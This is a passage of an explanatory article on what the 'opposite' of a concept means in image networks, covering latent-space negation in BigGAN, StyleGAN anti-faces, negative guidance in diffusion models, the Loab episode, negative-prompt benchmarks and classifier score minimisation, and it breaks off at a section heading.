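# Alien concepts in neural networks: the "opposite" of an image and what it shows about learned representations

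## What does it mean to ask a neural network for the opposite of a cat?

In work on image networks, the "opposite" of a cat is whatever results when someone takes a neural network that recognises or draws cats and pushes it away from them. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the program on examples, not by writing rules. People agree that cold is the opposite of hot, but they have no agreed opposite for a cat. The pseudonymous author blbadger points out in *Input Generation II* that a mountain has no obvious opposite either (a valley is only one candidate), and that a tree has no clear one.

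Neural networks still return something when asked for such an opposite. The blog AI Weirdness has pictures of the opposites of guacamole and jeans, and blbadger made opposites for all of one classifier's 1,000 categories. Getting an answer is weak evidence of anything, since the computation would have produced one whatever the network had learned. The direct evidence on these opposites is also thin, consisting mostly of a blog post, a figure caption, an artist's thread, a personal research site and one preprint. The computations behind them are much better understood.

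### From pictures to numbers and back

A colour image is a list of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. The example classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding* (Krishna and Pratt, 2024) takes in 3 × 224 × 224 of these numbers, about 150,000, and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each category it can recognise. Engineers train the network by showing it millions of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters until it gives the classifications they want, as *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes.

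The network processes an image through many layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list, or vector, that encodes the image at a given layer is the network's representation of the image at that layer. At the last stage, each category has its own list of weights. The network multiplies each number in the representation by the corresponding weight and adds up the results to get the category's class score, or logit. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of category c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all the categories, where S_c is the score of c.

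The opposite of a cat depends on whether we use the network's scores or its probabilities, because the probability of a cat also depends on the scores for other categories. Suppose a network classifies images only as cats or dogs, and an image scores 2 for each, so the probability of a cat is 50%. If the dog score drops to −1, the probability of a cat rises to about 95%, though the cat score has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which set out a way to make a picture typical of a category, uses the scores. Likewise, someone who tries to make an image less like a cat by lowering the probability may only make it more like a dog.

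A generator does the reverse, turning a vector into an image. Many of the generators in this field are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network turns random numbers into images while a second learns to tell those images from real photographs. BigGAN, introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), also takes a second vector that represents a category, so the same random numbers can produce a flower or a dog. StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), first converts 512 random numbers into another 512, then turns those into an image 1,024 pixels square.

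A list of 512 numbers fixes a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A network's latent space is the space of vectors from which it generates images or in which it places its inputs. Similar images tend to lie near each other there, and a generator can also make images from the points between familiar categories. In an AI Weirdness experiment, the midpoint between BigGAN's vectors for a saluki dog and a daisy produced a "dogflower".

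### Directions

A direction in a latent space is a fixed vector z′ that can be added to the vector z behind a picture to change the picture. In the notation of *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021), the new picture is G(z + α·z′), where G is the generator and α is the amount of z′ added. If z′ is chosen well, one thing in the picture changes, such as hair colour. The size of α sets how much it changes, and a negative α reverses the change.

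*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) describes a simple way to find the direction for an attribute, which is to average the vectors of all the faces that have it and subtract the average of those that lack it. Adding the direction for "bangs" to a face gives it a fringe that matches its hair. The direction also includes whatever accompanies the attribute in the training photographs, so adding the one for "man" also adds a moustache. These differences can be applied across groups. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) reproduces a well-known example in which "man with glasses" minus "man without glasses" plus "woman without glasses" gives a woman with glasses, though this only works properly when each term is an average of three vectors.

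Reversing the direction that adds glasses to a face produces a face without glasses, and people already had that pair in mind. A direction that makes images more cat-like can also be reversed, but nobody has a name for what that produces.

Researchers disagree about how far such lines can be trusted. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as straight directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a network may separate two classes cleanly without having any consistent direction that leads from one to the other. *SCALEX* (2025) reports that reusable directions are harder to find in diffusion models, which make a picture out of noise, because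 these models work in many repeated steps and take several inputs. In tests described in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), diffusion models drew an attribute at gradually increasing levels. The representations of the middle levels strayed from the straight line between the ends, and a curved path gave more faithful results beyond the ends than a straight one did. An opposite produced by straight-line arithmetic also lies beyond the familiar end of a line, so the same doubt applies to it.

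### Concepts, and alien ones

Here, a concept is a grouping of inputs that a network or a person can use to sort, predict or produce things. Someone who has the concept of a cat can pick out cats in new photographs, expect a half-hidden cat to have whiskers, and draw a passable cat. A network needs only one of these abilities. A classifier, for example, can sort images but not draw them. Philosophers dispute whether this amounts to having a concept in the full sense, but this definition doesn't depend on the answer.

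Barez and colleagues define a concept similarly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts and that need not have a natural description in human terms. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) uses a much broader definition, in which a machine concept is any property that some function of the machine defines, even "neuron 1383 fires". That is too broad here, because a calculation on the network defines every opposite, so every opposite would automatically count as one of the network's concepts. If the network must also use the grouping, we still have to find out whether a given opposite qualifies.

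An alien concept is one that a network uses and that people neither have nor readily recognise. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) reserves the word for ways of thinking that are incommensurable with ours, and says they are more likely in physics and mathematics than in everyday categories such as dogs and chairs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use it in a milder sense, for concepts that machines have and humans lack, and describe some ideas from a chess program as "alien, but learnable". The milder sense is better here because it leaves open whether people could learn the concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise distinguishes concepts that people already understand from those they could understand given the right explanation.

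A concept can lack a name without being alien. In a survey for *FaCT* (2025), researchers asked people to rate whether collections of images showed a single understandable concept, and warned them that some concepts would be visually clear but hard to name. Anyone who sees at once what belongs in such a collection has recognised the concept.

A strange picture is also not enough to show that a network has an alien concept. In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram starts with a generator that draws a cat in a party hat, resets some of its weights, and presents the resulting pictures as those of an alien mind. But damage to a machine also makes its output odd, and the pictures by themselves do not show that the altered network can sort or predict anything.

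Plain errors also need to be distinguished from alien concepts. A classifier that mistakes a blurred cat for a dog has two human categories and has applied them badly. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a harder case, in which adding barely visible noise to a picture of an apple makes a classifier confidently label it a toaster. The essay concludes that the network has learned a somewhat different abstraction from ours, one that agrees with ours on natural images but not on adversarially altered ones. That may be right, but one wrong label cannot establish it. The evidence would be much stronger if the same noise pattern pushed many unrelated pictures towards "toaster", and if the network also relied on that pattern in ordinary photographs.

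### Three ways to compute an opposite

At least three procedures go by the name of "the opposite", and they are not equivalent.

Negation multiplies every number in a vector by minus one, which reflects the vector through zero. AI Weirdness did this with BigGAN by setting a category to −100%. It warns that a second network trained on the same data might have very different opposites, because training involves chance.

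Reflection through the mean measures from the average representation instead of from zero. Karras and colleagues compute the average w̄ of their generator's vectors, which corresponds to a sort of average face, and then move any vector w to

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the face stays the same, and with ψ = 0 it becomes the average face. With ψ = −1 the vector is equally far from the average on the opposite side. More practically, values between 0 and 1 pull faces towards the average, which improves picture quality but reduces variety. A few lines in a figure caption describe the "anti-face" that negative values produce.

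Minimising the class score requires a classifier and a starting image. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Arlington explain how to raise a score by calculating how a small change to each part of the image would alter it, taking a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeating until the score passes a threshold. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the score instead. blbadger made opposites this way and then described the result as the negative of the original input. However, negation reverses the sign of every number in a vector, whereas minimising lowers one score without otherwise constraining how the image changes.

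None of these is a photographic negative, which inverts the colours of the image itself but still shows a cat. The network computes a new representation from the inverted image, and that representation need not be the original multiplied by minus one. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) describes a test in which ten people classified normal and negative pictures of traffic signs. It proposes that people notice the loss of colour and look for the sign's most distinctive feature.

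### A cat in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents each image with only two numbers. The cat is at (4, 3) and the average image is at (3, 1).

Negation sends the cat to (−4, −3). The step from the cat to the average is (−1, −2), and repeating that step from the average gives the reflection, (2, −1).

Now let the cat score measure how far a point lies along the cat's direction, the line from zero through (4, 3). The score is 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, so the cat scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

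| Point | Position | Cat score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Average image | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Cat reflected through the mean | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Cat negated | (−4, −3) | −5 |

The two opposites are far apart. The reflected point is less cat-like than the average image, but its cat score is still above zero. The negated point's score is as far below zero as the cat's is above it.

The score has no minimum. The negated cat scores −5, a point ten times as far from zero in the same direction scores −50, and the score keeps falling with distance. The search therefore needs a limit, and the choice of limit determines the answer. If the point must stay within 5 units of zero, the search ends at (−4, −3), the same point that negation gave. If it must stay as close to the average image as the cat is, the search ends near (1.2, −0.3), with a score of about 0.8. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*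 uses a softer limit when it maximises a score, a penalty of λ times the squared length of the image vector. When the same penalty is used to minimise the score in the two-dimensional example, the search stops at (−4, −3) for λ = 0.1 and at (−1.6, −1.2) for λ = 0.25. In a real classifier, the search runs through pixels and the score depends on them through many nonlinear layers, so the starting image can also affect the result.

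Negation has its own weakness because its result depends on where zero lies. If we subtract (3, 1) from every vector, the average image sits at zero, the cat moves to (1, 2), and its negation is (−1, −2). In the original coordinates, that is (2, −1), the reflected point. The shift changes the cat's opposite, even though the distances between images stay the same and an engineer could adjust the next layer to keep the network's output exactly the same. For BigGAN's random input, negation and reflection agree because Brock and colleagues draw those numbers in training from a bell curve centred on zero. StyleGAN learns its second set of 512 numbers, and their average need not be zero.

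"The opposite of a cat" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the procedure, the zero point and any limit on the search. Once these are fixed, a network will produce an opposite for anything. That opposite may reflect a category of the network's own, which it uses to sort, predict or produce images, or it may only be the point where the calculation happened to stop.

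## How does an image generator make an opposite?

To get the opposite of jeans from BigGAN, a user reverses the sign of the vector of 128 numbers that represents jeans, then runs the generator as usual. StyleGAN needs a similar operation on a different vector. Diffusion models, which most people now use to make images from text, have no single vector to reverse, so the user has to steer the image away from a category at every step of generation.

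### Reversing a category in BigGAN

BigGAN builds an image in stages, from a grid of 4 × 4 cells up to the full picture. Each stage has many features, which are maps of how strongly a pattern appears at each place, and BigGAN rescales them all to a standard average and spread. Brock and colleagues then join the category vector to some of the random numbers and multiply the result by learned weights, which gives every feature a gain (a number that multiplies it) and a bias (a number added to it). The gains centre on 1 and the biases on 0, so a vector of zeros would leave the rescaled features unchanged. The category vector is also an input to the first layer, which produces the 4 × 4 grid.

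Random numbers aside, if the jeans vector raises a feature's gain to 1.3 and its bias to 0.2, the negated vector lowers the gain to 0.7 and the bias to −0.2, so it dampens whatever the jeans vector amplifies. After each of these adjustments, the network sets negative values to zero, and the later stages work with what remains, so the result is not a reversed picture of jeans.

Janelle Shane, who writes AI Weirdness, tried this in 2019 with Ganbreeder, a website by Joel Simon that let users mix BigGAN's categories in any proportion. She started by subtracting a shopping cart from a horse cart. At 75% horse cart and −75% shopping cart, the wheels were gone and the picture showed a furry four-legged creature. She then set single categories to −100%. Guacamole gave a tower and a cloaked figure, a drilling platform gave a leafy green creature, and a birdhouse gave some kind of cat. She also showed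 the results for jeans and eggnog but didn't try to name them.

Shane noticed that small indoor things tend to turn into large landscapes, and organic things into geometric ones. Her examples fit this pattern loosely. The drilling platform and the birdhouse turned from built things into living ones, which fits if the pattern also works in reverse. But nobody counted how often it holds, and a viewer who already knows that a picture is the opposite of guacamole will find some contrast in it. A fairer test would negate all 1,000 categories and ask people who had not seen the starting category to sort the results. The pattern might also be specific to this one BigGAN, given Shane's warning about retraining.

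*A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2019) partly explains why negated category vectors can produce images that look like something, even though BigGAN never trained on them. Li and colleagues left a trained BigGAN unchanged and searched for category vectors that would make scenes outside its 1,000 categories, such as plazas and hotel rooms. A separate classifier recognised the intended scene in 49% of the resulting images, compared with 17% of images from the closest existing categories. The space around the trained vectors therefore contains others that produce usable pictures. It also contains vectors that produce unrecognisable images, as Li and colleagues found when they added increasing random noise to the vector for a daisy. A negated vector is exactly as far from zero as the original, but that alone does not tell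 us which kind of image it will produce.

Negating a vector twice restores it, so the opposite of the opposite of a birdhouse is a birdhouse. Even in this simplest case, though, the relation holds between vectors rather than kinds of thing, so the opposite of a cat need not be a birdhouse. The cat in Shane's picture came from negating the birdhouse vector, but BigGAN's cat categories have their own vectors, and negating one of those gives a different result.

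Changing a generator's random input can also produce opposites. For *Visualizing Semiotics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Osmany (2023) trained a classifier on web images for the words "radiant", "minimal", "evil" and "dense", with 6,400 images for each word, and then learned directions in BigGAN's random input that raised or lowered the classifier's scores. Pictures of cats pushed away from "minimal" became more detailed and more like photographs, as most people would have predicted. In one case, a running shoe pushed away from "evil" became a robed figure. Osmany saw religious connotations in the figure, and so an opposite of evil, but called the observation subjective. Since guacamole also produced a cloaked figure, it may just be that BigGAN often produces upright, draped shapes when pushed off its usual categories.

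### Anti-faces

StyleGAN's opposites are less strange because Karras and colleagues trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces, so it draws a face, or something close to one, from any vector. A negative ψ moves a face's vector to the other side of the average and produces what they call an "anti-face". They report that viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and gender often flip between a face and its anti-face. An old man with glasses who looks to the left might become a young woman without glasses who looks to the right.

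People already have most of these opposites. Old and young, long and short, left and right are ordinary pairs, and the anti-face applies several of them at once. The only unfamiliar part is the claim that the resulting person, as a whole, is the opposite of the first one. (Psychologists have studied anti-faces in human perception too.)

Attributes often flip, but not always, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a weighted sum of the numbers in w is positive for faces with glasses and negative for faces without them, and the average face scores −3 because most people in the photographs wear none. Reflection with ψ = −1 turns a score s into −6 − s. A face with glasses at +2 moves to −8 and loses them, but a face without glasses at −4 moves to −2 and still has none. Only a face below −6 would gain a pair. An attribute flips reliably in both directions only when the average face scores close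 to zero, the boundary between having the attribute and lacking it.

This also assumes that a straight-line measure of glasses exists. Karras and colleagues tested that assumption for 40 attributes by measuring how well a flat boundary in the latent space separated faces with an attribute from faces without it. On their scale, where lower scores mean cleaner separation, StyleGAN's learned space scored 3.79 and a traditional generator's input space scored 10.78. Flips should therefore be cleaner in the learned space, but the only published evidence for the flips is one figure and its caption.

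BigGAN's opposites are reflections through zero, while StyleGAN's are reflections through the average face. In BigGAN, zero is the setting at which the category leaves the features unchanged. The design doesn't force the average of the 1,000 category vectors to be zero, so reflecting jeans through that average could produce a different image from the one Shane got. StyleGAN's centre is a face that anyone can look at, and Karras and colleagues found a similar one in every network they trained. A viewer can therefore check what "equally far from the average face, on the other side" means. "Minus one times jeans" is harder to interpret because BigGAN's zero need not correspond to any neutral picture.

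An image's opposite may be badly drawn even when the generator can draw the centre point between them. In BigGAN, a list of random numbers and its negation are equally likely in training, but StyleGAN's learned vectors have no such symmetry. Karras and colleagues note that the learned space may contain regions that no random input maps to, where the generator produces poor images. Reflecting a face's vector through the centre can give a point in one of these regions.

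### How guidance works

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise covering a picture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats, typically for 20 steps or more. Given the noisy picture x at some step, the model can predict the noise without a text prompt, written ε(x), or with a prompt c, written ε(x, c). One network can do both because engineers blank out the prompt for some of the training examples.

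Guidance combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε(x) + w[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The bracket contains the difference the prompt makes, and the weight w sets how much of that difference to use. At w = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it follows the prompt normally. Above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect, which usually gives pictures that match the text better but vary less.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, as *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) sets out. Let p(x) be the probability of a picture, p(x|c) its probability given the prompt, and p(c|x) the probability that the prompt fits the picture. Bayes' rule gives p(c|x) = p(x|c)·p(c)/p(x). Now take logarithms and ask how each term changes as the picture changes, which mathematicians write as the gradient ∇. The term p(c) does not depend on the picture, so it drops out:

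∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)

A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, the gradient of the log probability with its sign reversed. The bracket in the guidance formula is therefore the direction that makes the picture fit the prompt less well, and removing that predicted noise makes it fit better. In effect the model contains a classifier for "cat" that nobody trained separately. Adding w times the bracket to ε(x) steers towards pictures in proportion to

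p(x)·p(c|x)^w

which *Reflected Flow Matching* (2024) states for each level of noise.

Some papers define the guidance weight differently. *All but One* (2023), for example, writes guidance as (1 + γ)ε(x, c) − γε(x), so w = 1 + γ. Setting γ = −1 therefore only removes the prompt's effect, and the w = −1 used here corresponds to γ = −2.

With w = −1, the guidance formula becomes 2ε(x) − ε(x, c). This has the same form as the reflection that makes an anti-face, with the prediction for no prompt replacing the average face. But StyleGAN reflects one vector once and generates the image from the result, while a diffusion model reflects a prediction at every step, and each later step starts from an image that the earlier reflections have changed.

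### Very small probabilities decide the result

In the idealised formula, setting w = −1 divides the probability of each picture by the probability that it shows a cat. Suppose the only possible pictures are a tabby, a fox and a car park, all equally common, and the model gives them cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001.

| Picture | Cat probability | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
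| Tabby | 0.9 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Fox | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Car park | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99% |

The weights at w = −1 are 1/0.9, 1/0.1 and 1/0.001, or about 1.1, 10 and 1,000, and each share is the weight divided by their total. So far the result seems reasonable, since a car park is less like a cat than a fox is.

If we add a staircase that is just as common but has a cat probability of 0.00001, its weight is 100,000, so it takes 99% of the total and the car park falls to 1%. The difference between the model's two probabilities decides the opposite, even though most people would say only that neither is a cat, and no one has an opinion on whether a staircase is a hundred times less cat-like than a car park. People have little reason to check such numbers in ordinary use, because at w = 1 the car park and the staircase together receive only about 0.1% of the weight.

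The result also depends on how common a picture is. By Bayes' rule, dividing p(x) by p(c|x) is the same, up to a constant, as dividing p(x)² by p(x|c). A weight of −1 therefore favours pictures that are common overall but almost absent among pictures of cats. A picture can be favoured because it is very common on the internet, even if a person wouldn't consider it especially unlike cats.

The formula may also have no definite answer. If the model's cat probabilities can get as close to zero as you like, the weights can grow without limit and need not add up to a finite total. Minimising a class score without a constraint had a similar problem. A real generator will still return a picture, because it stops after a fixed number of steps.

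### Why real generators miss the ideal

The formula assigns a weight to each finished picture. Real generators only approximate this, even when their predictions are perfect, because guidance applies the weighting separately at each level of noise. Under heavy noise the model cannot distinguish some pictures, so it divides by the average of their cat probabilities. This gives a different result from dividing by each picture's own probability and then averaging.

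In the three-picture case, suppose there is enough noise to make the fox and the car park look identical while the tabby remains distinct. The fox and the car park then share a cat probability of (0.1 + 0.001)/2, or 0.0505. Each receives a weight of about 20, and together they take 97% of the total, compared with 99.9% in the ideal calculation. The early steps therefore push away from the tabby less strongly than they should. They also weight the fox and the car park equally, although the ideal formula gives the car park a hundred times the weight of the fox. The later steps have to correct for both errors, starting from wherever the early steps ended.

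Imperfect predictions make this worse. A model learns them from examples, and a negative weight pushes it towards pictures that rarely or never appeared with the prompt in training, so it has had little training in predicting what the prompt changes there. The generator also moves in finite steps and can overshoot. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026), a paper on negative guidance in fast image generators, shows an extreme case. Guo and Du applied ordinary guidance to a model built to finish in very few steps, with "lake" as the thing to avoid. The lake stayed in the image, and the colours became badly oversaturated.

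### Negative weights, negative prompts and plain words

A negative weight on "cat" names something to avoid and gives no other destination. A negative prompt comes paired with a positive one. The user might ask for "a pet" and give "cat" as the negative prompt, and the model then replaces the prediction for no prompt with the prediction for "cat":

ε̂ = ε(x, cat) + w[ε(x, pet) − ε(x, cat)]

*Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes this as extrapolating from the negative prediction through the positive one and past it. The result should be a pet that is not a cat, such as a rabbit, which few people would call the opposite of a cat.

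The two procedures are equivalent when the positive prompt is blank, because the formula then simplifies to ε(x) + (1 − w)[ε(x, cat) − ε(x)], which is guidance by "cat" with a weight of 1 − w. With a blank prompt, a scale of 2 gives the weight of −1 discussed above, and a scale of 7 gives −6. The terms also overlap in the literature. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) obtains its version of negative prompting by reversing the sign of the guidance scale.

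Typing "the opposite of a cat" works differently, because the whole phrase is a positive prompt and the model moves towards pictures that fit it. Which pictures fit depends on how people use words. English speakers often contrast cats with dogs, so a dog would be an unsurprising result. It would reflect an association in the captions, not the far end of any direction in the image model. Image generators also handle negation in sentences poorly. Guo and Du note that a prompt for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces a scientist with glasses, sometimes more often than a prompt that doesn't mention glasses.

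### Loab

The best-known opposite from a text-to-image generator is a woman's face. In April 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, typed "Brando::-1", asking for a picture as different as possible from Marlon Brando. PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* reports that the generator returned something like a company logo with the lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". To see whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, Swanson typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". Instead, the generator returned several pictures of what looked like the same older woman, who had a devastated expression and red triangles on her cheeks. Swanson called her Loab, after a word in one of the images, and published the story that September.

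There was little reason to expect the second prompt to produce Brando. Negating a vector twice restores it, but a negative weight does not keep the information needed to get back to the original prompt. The second prompt described the logo in a few words and did not mention Brando, so the second calculation favoured whatever was least like that description by the model's measure. Brando's face was only one candidate among all the pictures that are not logos.

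The arithmetic of negative weights is consistent with some of these results. Logos are common online and rarely related to Brando. Dividing by small probabilities can concentrate nearly all the weight on one kind of picture, which might be why the same face came back several times. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody has published how the unnamed generator handled "::-1", and it may not have used the guidance formula.

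Swanson then combined a picture of Loab with other pictures, including one of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, and reported that many of the results were gory. Loab's face survived repeated mixing, while the faces of most celebrities became distorted. Swanson suggested that Loab's traits are all equally far from something and still form a cohesive concept for the generator. The formula does not support the claim about equal distance, because it favors low probability and does not make distances equal. The face persisted when Loab's picture was used as a positive prompt, which suggests that this generator could easily encode and redraw it but does not show that the face has any special place opposite the logo.

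Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) reports that Swanson withheld the generator's name to avoid starting a trend for gory pictures. It adds that the exact prompts are not public and that outsiders don't know whether some pictures of Loab were less unsettling. Neither account gives the settings, the starting noise or the number of attempts. Swanson told PC Gamer that the pattern seemed to hold in several generators, perhaps because they share a component or a training set, but had not experimented extensively. Nobody has independently reproduced the route from "Brando::-1" to Loab. Giving another generator her picture and getting her back would not count, because that only tests whether the generator can copy a face.

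Some people also objected to the link with horror, saying that the story stigmatised disability or treated an ordinary woman's looks as frightening. Swanson agreed that the generator had made an association it should not have, and said that Loab just looked very sad in the first pictures.

### How well negative guidance works

Later research has mostly dealt with the narrower task of keeping a named thing out of a picture. Guo and Du built a hard test from 200 pairs of prompts. In most pairs, the unwanted thing is an essential part of the wanted one, such as the wheels of a bicycle. They generated two pictures for each pair, from different starting noise, and a language model that can read images judged whether the unwanted part was missing and whether the picture otherwise matched the prompt. These are some of the results, as shares of pictures that passed.

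| Generator and method | Unwanted part missing | Rest of prompt followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Stable Diffusion 3.5, no negative guidance | 0.195 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary guidance with a negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, retuned | 0.320 | 0.975 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 0.420 | 0.980 |
| VSF, tuned for avoidance | 0.545 | 0.870 |
| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 0.190 | 0.973 |
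| Qwen-Image, negation in words | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Nano Banana | 0.498 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o | 0.705 | 0.978 |

Without any negative guidance, about a fifth of the pictures passed, partly because some of the main prompts hint at the absence with words such as "empty". Ordinary negative prompting raised that to under a third. GPT-4o did best, but still left the unwanted part in about three pictures out of ten. These generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The automatic judge could also be wrong, although people also rated VSF well above the other methods included in a small check on ten prompts.

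VSF works inside the part of the model where words in the prompt affect regions of the picture. Each word has a key, which determines which regions match it, and a value, which is what those regions receive. VSF keeps an unwanted word's key but reverses the sign of its value. A region that is starting to look like a wheel still matches "wheel", but the reversed value it receives cancels the wheel. Guo and Du compare this to noise-cancelling headphones.

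They also tried reversing the whole text vector of the negative prompt, the closest equivalent to what Shane did with jeans, but this had almost no effect. They suggest this is because reversing everything also reverses the key, which sends the cancelling signal to the regions that look least like the unwanted thing. Negating a vector can therefore produce a striking opposite in one network and almost no change in another, depending on what the network does with the vector afterwards.

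The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) summarises earlier findings on image models, in which a negative prompt removed the unwanted feature when used in the middle steps but did very little when used only in the late steps. When used only in the early steps, it could add the feature to a picture that would otherwise have lacked it. This makes it harder to interpret the result of a negative weight as the opposite of a concept, since the weight can introduce the concept it is meant to avoid.

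Negative prompts work much better for fixing mistakes. *Guiding What Not to Generate* automates the process. One model describes a first attempt, and another picks out details that contradict the request and turns them into negative prompts. For "a brown bird and a blue bear", the negatives included "two bears". On a test of prompts that specify colours, counts and positions, the overall score rose from 0.061 to 0.417 for the generator SDXL, from 0.296 to 0.571 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.314 to 0.571 for FLUX. Some of the benefit may have little to do with what the negative prompt names. When the request included three laptops and the picture showed one, the irrelevant negative "wooden table" increased the model's attention to the word "three" more than "one laptop" did. Across ten such prompts, the targeted negative had the larger effect in only six.

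### Pets that are not any known pet

Negative guidance can also push a picture out of every familiar member of a category while keeping it inside the category. An early example is Richardson, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptLab*, who set out to make new kinds of pet. They did not reverse anything. They searched for a new word vector whose pictures would be close to "pet" and far from "cat", "dog" and other known pets, measuring closeness with CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a shared latent space. The search minimised

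similarity to the known pets + λ(1 − similarity to "pet")

where λ sets the balance. At regular intervals, for example every 250 steps, the program made a picture with the current vector and asked a second model what kind of pet it showed. If the answer was "hamster", hamsters joined the list of things to avoid.

Without the positive term, a staircase could satisfy the rest of the formula. Even with it, Richardson and colleagues had to limit the similarity scores, because otherwise the generator began to write the category's name in the picture, which CLIP scored as a close match.

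*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) does the same job during a single run of a diffusion model. At each step, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, identifies the pet in an estimate of the finished picture. The method then adds that pet's name to the negative prompt for the remaining steps. This adds about 13 seconds to a picture that normally takes 22, while ConceptLab needs about eight minutes to learn each new concept.

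The comparison used 100 images from each of four categories, with GPT-4o as one of the judges. Asking Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a "creative" pet, plant, garment or vehicle gave a novelty score of 0.230, and ConceptLab scored 0.238. The adaptive method reached 0.401 with its best vision-language model, and the judge accepted 92% of its images as members of the category, against 86% for ConceptLab. GPT-4o could not assign about 87 of the adaptive method's 100 pets to any known kind. In a separate study, 25 participants also rated the method highly on novelty and fit to the category.

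The accumulating list seems essential. A list of 28 known examples fixed in advance scored only 0.100 for novelty, and naming only what was visible at the current step scored 0.060. The generator can produce many familiar pets, and blocking one can lead to another.

An unclassifiable pet is closer to an alien concept than a negated pair of jeans is, because it has a place among recognisable neighbours. But one picture is not a category. ConceptLab learns a vector that lets the generator draw its invention again in a new scene, although Golan and colleagues found that a building made this way came out differently each time. They also had a model write detailed captions of their own creative images, then tried to recreate the images from the captions. Novelty fell to 0.187, and the judge accepted only 66% of the results as members of their category. The pictures may have contained something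 that words could not convey, the captions may have been poor, or the generator may have drawn the odd descriptions badly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

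## How does an image classifier make an opposite?

A classifier cannot generate images, so making an opposite means changing the pixels of a supplied picture until its score for a category falls. The network's weights stay fixed. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of methods that build pictures this way, compares the process to ordinary training, which adjusts the weights and keeps the pictures unchanged.

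The opposites that blbadger published come from GoogLeNet, a classifier that won a 2014 competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Lowering a score step by step

In the basic set-up, which *Image Generation with Classification Models I* on the same site explains, the starting picture is an almost uniform grey with faint random noise. A picture of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours gives the search 268,203 numbers to adjust. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise as each of these numbers rose, and each step moves the picture against it,

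new picture = old picture − ε × gradient

where ε sets the size of the step. The program repeats this a few hundred times.

Suppose a picture had only three numbers and the gradient was (2, −1, 0). With ε = 0.1, the first number falls by 0.2, the second rises by 0.1 and the third stays the same. The score drops by about 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The program then has to recalculate the gradient, which changes with the picture because the score depends on the pixels through many layers.

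The search can stop at a picture when no small change would lower its score, even if a very different picture would score much lower. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) makes the same point about raising a score, noting that following the gradient finds only a local maximum. A category can therefore have many opposites, and a single run finds one of them.

Lowering an image's cat score usually does more than erase the cat and leave a grey picture, because some of the weights in GoogLeNet's last stage are negative. A feature can therefore count against a category, as Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The features themselves cannot fall below zero. Suppose the cat score equals 2 × whiskers − 1 × wheels − 3 × fins. A picture with whiskers at 4 and no wheels or fins scores 8, and removing the whiskers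 lowers the score to 0. Lowering it further requires adding a feature with a negative weight, and fins lower it fastest. A classifier's opposite is therefore largely a picture of what the network has learned to count as evidence against the category.

Negative pictures of this kind existed before blbadger's. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) built pictures that strongly activate single neurons (individual numbers computed inside a layer) in GoogLeNet. They note that the method normally yields one extremely positive example and, with some creativity, a very negative one too. The negative picture shows what suppresses the neuron. It is harder to interpret than a picture with a low class score, because a neuron's value passes through later layers, which may never receive the negative part.

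### Why the pictures need smoothing

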